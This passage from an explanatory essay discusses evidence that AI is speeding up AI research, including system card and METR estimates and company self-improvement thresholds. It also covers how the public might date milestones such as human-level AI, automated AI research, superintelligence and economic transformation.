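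Other companies give less precise evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers the first model the company has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In one test, as therandomarchivist reports in *2027*, GPT-6.2 Astra rewrote the training process for a small language model and cut the training time by an average of 43%. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol cut it by 15%. This is real AI research, but the test used short experiments on a single type of chip, and a method that speeds up training for a small model may not work for a large one.

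Companies also set different thresholds for self-improvement. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra thought METR's findings showed Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a "Critical" level above "High". A model could reach it by speeding up progress to five times its 2024 rate for several months, which is far more than a doubling.

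None of these measurements shows that the feedback can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that it was still too weak to do so but was getting stronger. The outcome depends on whether each gain is smaller or larger than the last, as with the successive redesigns that Walsh described. A single measurement of the pace of research cannot distinguish the two cases. If AI first raises the pace to 1.7 times the original and each later gain is half the one before, the pace levels off at 2.4 times the original. If each later gain is instead 10% larger than the one before, the pace keeps rising until something else stops it.

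A forecaster would need several measurements, made in the same way, to see whether the gains were growing. Anthropic's estimates of at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5 and 1.7 for Haiku 5.5, and METR's estimate of 1.9, cover different sets of models, so some of the apparent rise may be the same acceleration measured with more data. METR explained that its figure was higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

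Companies also keep adding chips, which can speed up research even if the feedback from AI improving AI is weak. The clearest test would be to hold the supply of chips constant and see whether progress kept accelerating, but no company has a commercial reason to do this. There is good evidence that AI is helping to improve AI, the process Altman described in 2025, but no public evidence yet of a self-sustaining intelligence explosion.

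### Which milestones the public could date

Human-level AI is the easiest milestone to date if people first agree on a test. Metaculus will eventually be able to name the day a company announced a system that met Metaculus's conditions, but people who prefer other definitions will continue to give other dates. When an ability has a checkable result, the date doesn't depend on which definition people prefer. Anyone can say when AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, because the proof appeared on 20 November and the volunteers certified it the next day.

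Automated AI research should leave a clear record inside the company that achieves it, including who proposed each experiment and how long it took. Outsiders might learn of it only later. METR's November 2026 report, for example, came out about a year after the acceleration it measured began. If a company stopped employing human researchers and its models continued to improve, outsiders could tell without seeing its internal data. But a company might keep its researchers for other reasons, so this public sign could appear late or never.

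A mind only slightly better than the best people would be hard to identify. To show that an AI doctor makes slightly better decisions than the best human doctors, researchers would have to follow many patients. Superintelligence should be obvious much sooner once people can use it, but the public would probably still learn of it late because companies don't release their best models immediately. Even the developers might not notice when it happens. Vinge wrote in 1993 that the event that triggered the change "will likely be unexpected", perhaps even to the researchers involved.

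Bostrom compared crossing into the singularity to falling into a black hole, where you can pass the event horizon, the point of no return, without noticing. Seth also thinks people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight, because an exponential curve looks flat behind you and steep ahead of you wherever you stand on it. His argument is sound for the accelerating change Kurzweil describes, which has no special point, but it doesn't apply to the creation of the first superhuman mind, which is a definite event even if nobody recognises it at the time.

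The transformation of society is the milestone most likely to be dated by historians. Economic statistics could help, but how quickly depends on the size of the change. Suppose world output normally grows by 3% a year, and random events typically move that figure up or down by 1.5 percentage points. Economists would notice a jump to 10% in the first year's statistics, but they would need about nine years of figures to be reasonably sure that a rise to 4% was real.
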